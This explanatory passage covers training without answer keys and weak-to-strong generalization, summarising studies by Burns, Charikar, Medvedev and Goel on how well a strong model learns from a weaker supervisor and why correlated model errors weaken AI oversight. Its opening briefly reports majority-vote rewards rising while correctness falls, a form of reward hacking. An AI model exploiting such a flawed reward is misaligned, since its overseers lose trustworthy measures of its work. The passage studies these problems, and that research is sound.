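Some methods use no answer key and reward whichever answer the model gives most often. In one study, only 37% of these majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the marks given to individual answers were correct, because a wrong answer seldom matched a wrong majority answer and so was still marked wrong. As training goes on, the model's answers become more alike, and wrong answers are marked correct more often. In another study, the share of correct marks fell from 80% to 48% within about 260 steps,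 while the reward kept rising.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

A model may also learn from a less capable one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people will have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels and let it label new examples.
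2. Train a large model on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see what it could have achieved.

The measure of success is how much of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling the student recovers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half. When GPT-4 learned language tasks from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap. An extra term in the loss, which rewards the student for favouring its own confident predictions over the teacher's labels, raised its performance to nearly the level of GPT-3.5. In predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, the plain method recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

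In online learning, a student can outperform its teacher, but the proof requires the teacher's errors to be independent. A trained network used as a teacher repeats its mistakes on the same input and on similar ones. A student that can copy this teacher perfectly, and is trained until it does, will inherit all of its mistakes.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a guarantee that needs no assumption about the teacher's errors. It concerns predicting numbers with squared loss. The student picks the rule closest to the teacher's labels from a convex class, meaning one that contains every average of its members, and the target belongs to that class. Picture the class as a solid shape and the teacher as a point outside it. The student is the nearest point of the shape, so the lines from there to the teacher and to the target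 meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. It follows that

student's squared error ≤ teacher's squared error − squared difference between student and teacher

If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the student ends up 0.04 away from the teacher's labels, the student's error is at most 0.06. The improvement comes from the teacher's errors that the student's class cannot express. If the student's class contains the teacher's rule, the student's distance from the teacher is zero and the bound gives no improvement.

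That condition is hard for large networks to meet, because they can fit almost any labels. Medvedev and colleagues (2025) proved in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that a student can still outperform its teacher in simple two-layer networks, provided that the student is much larger and training stops early. Early stopping plays the same role when labels are flipped at random.

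Burns and colleagues pointed out two reasons their experiment may make the method look better than it is. Large models were trained on a great deal of human text, so they may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors. They may also have learned the tasks from that text, so the weak labels may only have had to bring out what they had already learned. Goel and colleagues (2025) added a third reason in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*. They found that the student gains most when it and its teacher know different things, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

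Taking a vote among several models also helps less when they make similar mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, nine of the strongest available models, acting as judges, gave about as much information as two independent judges would.
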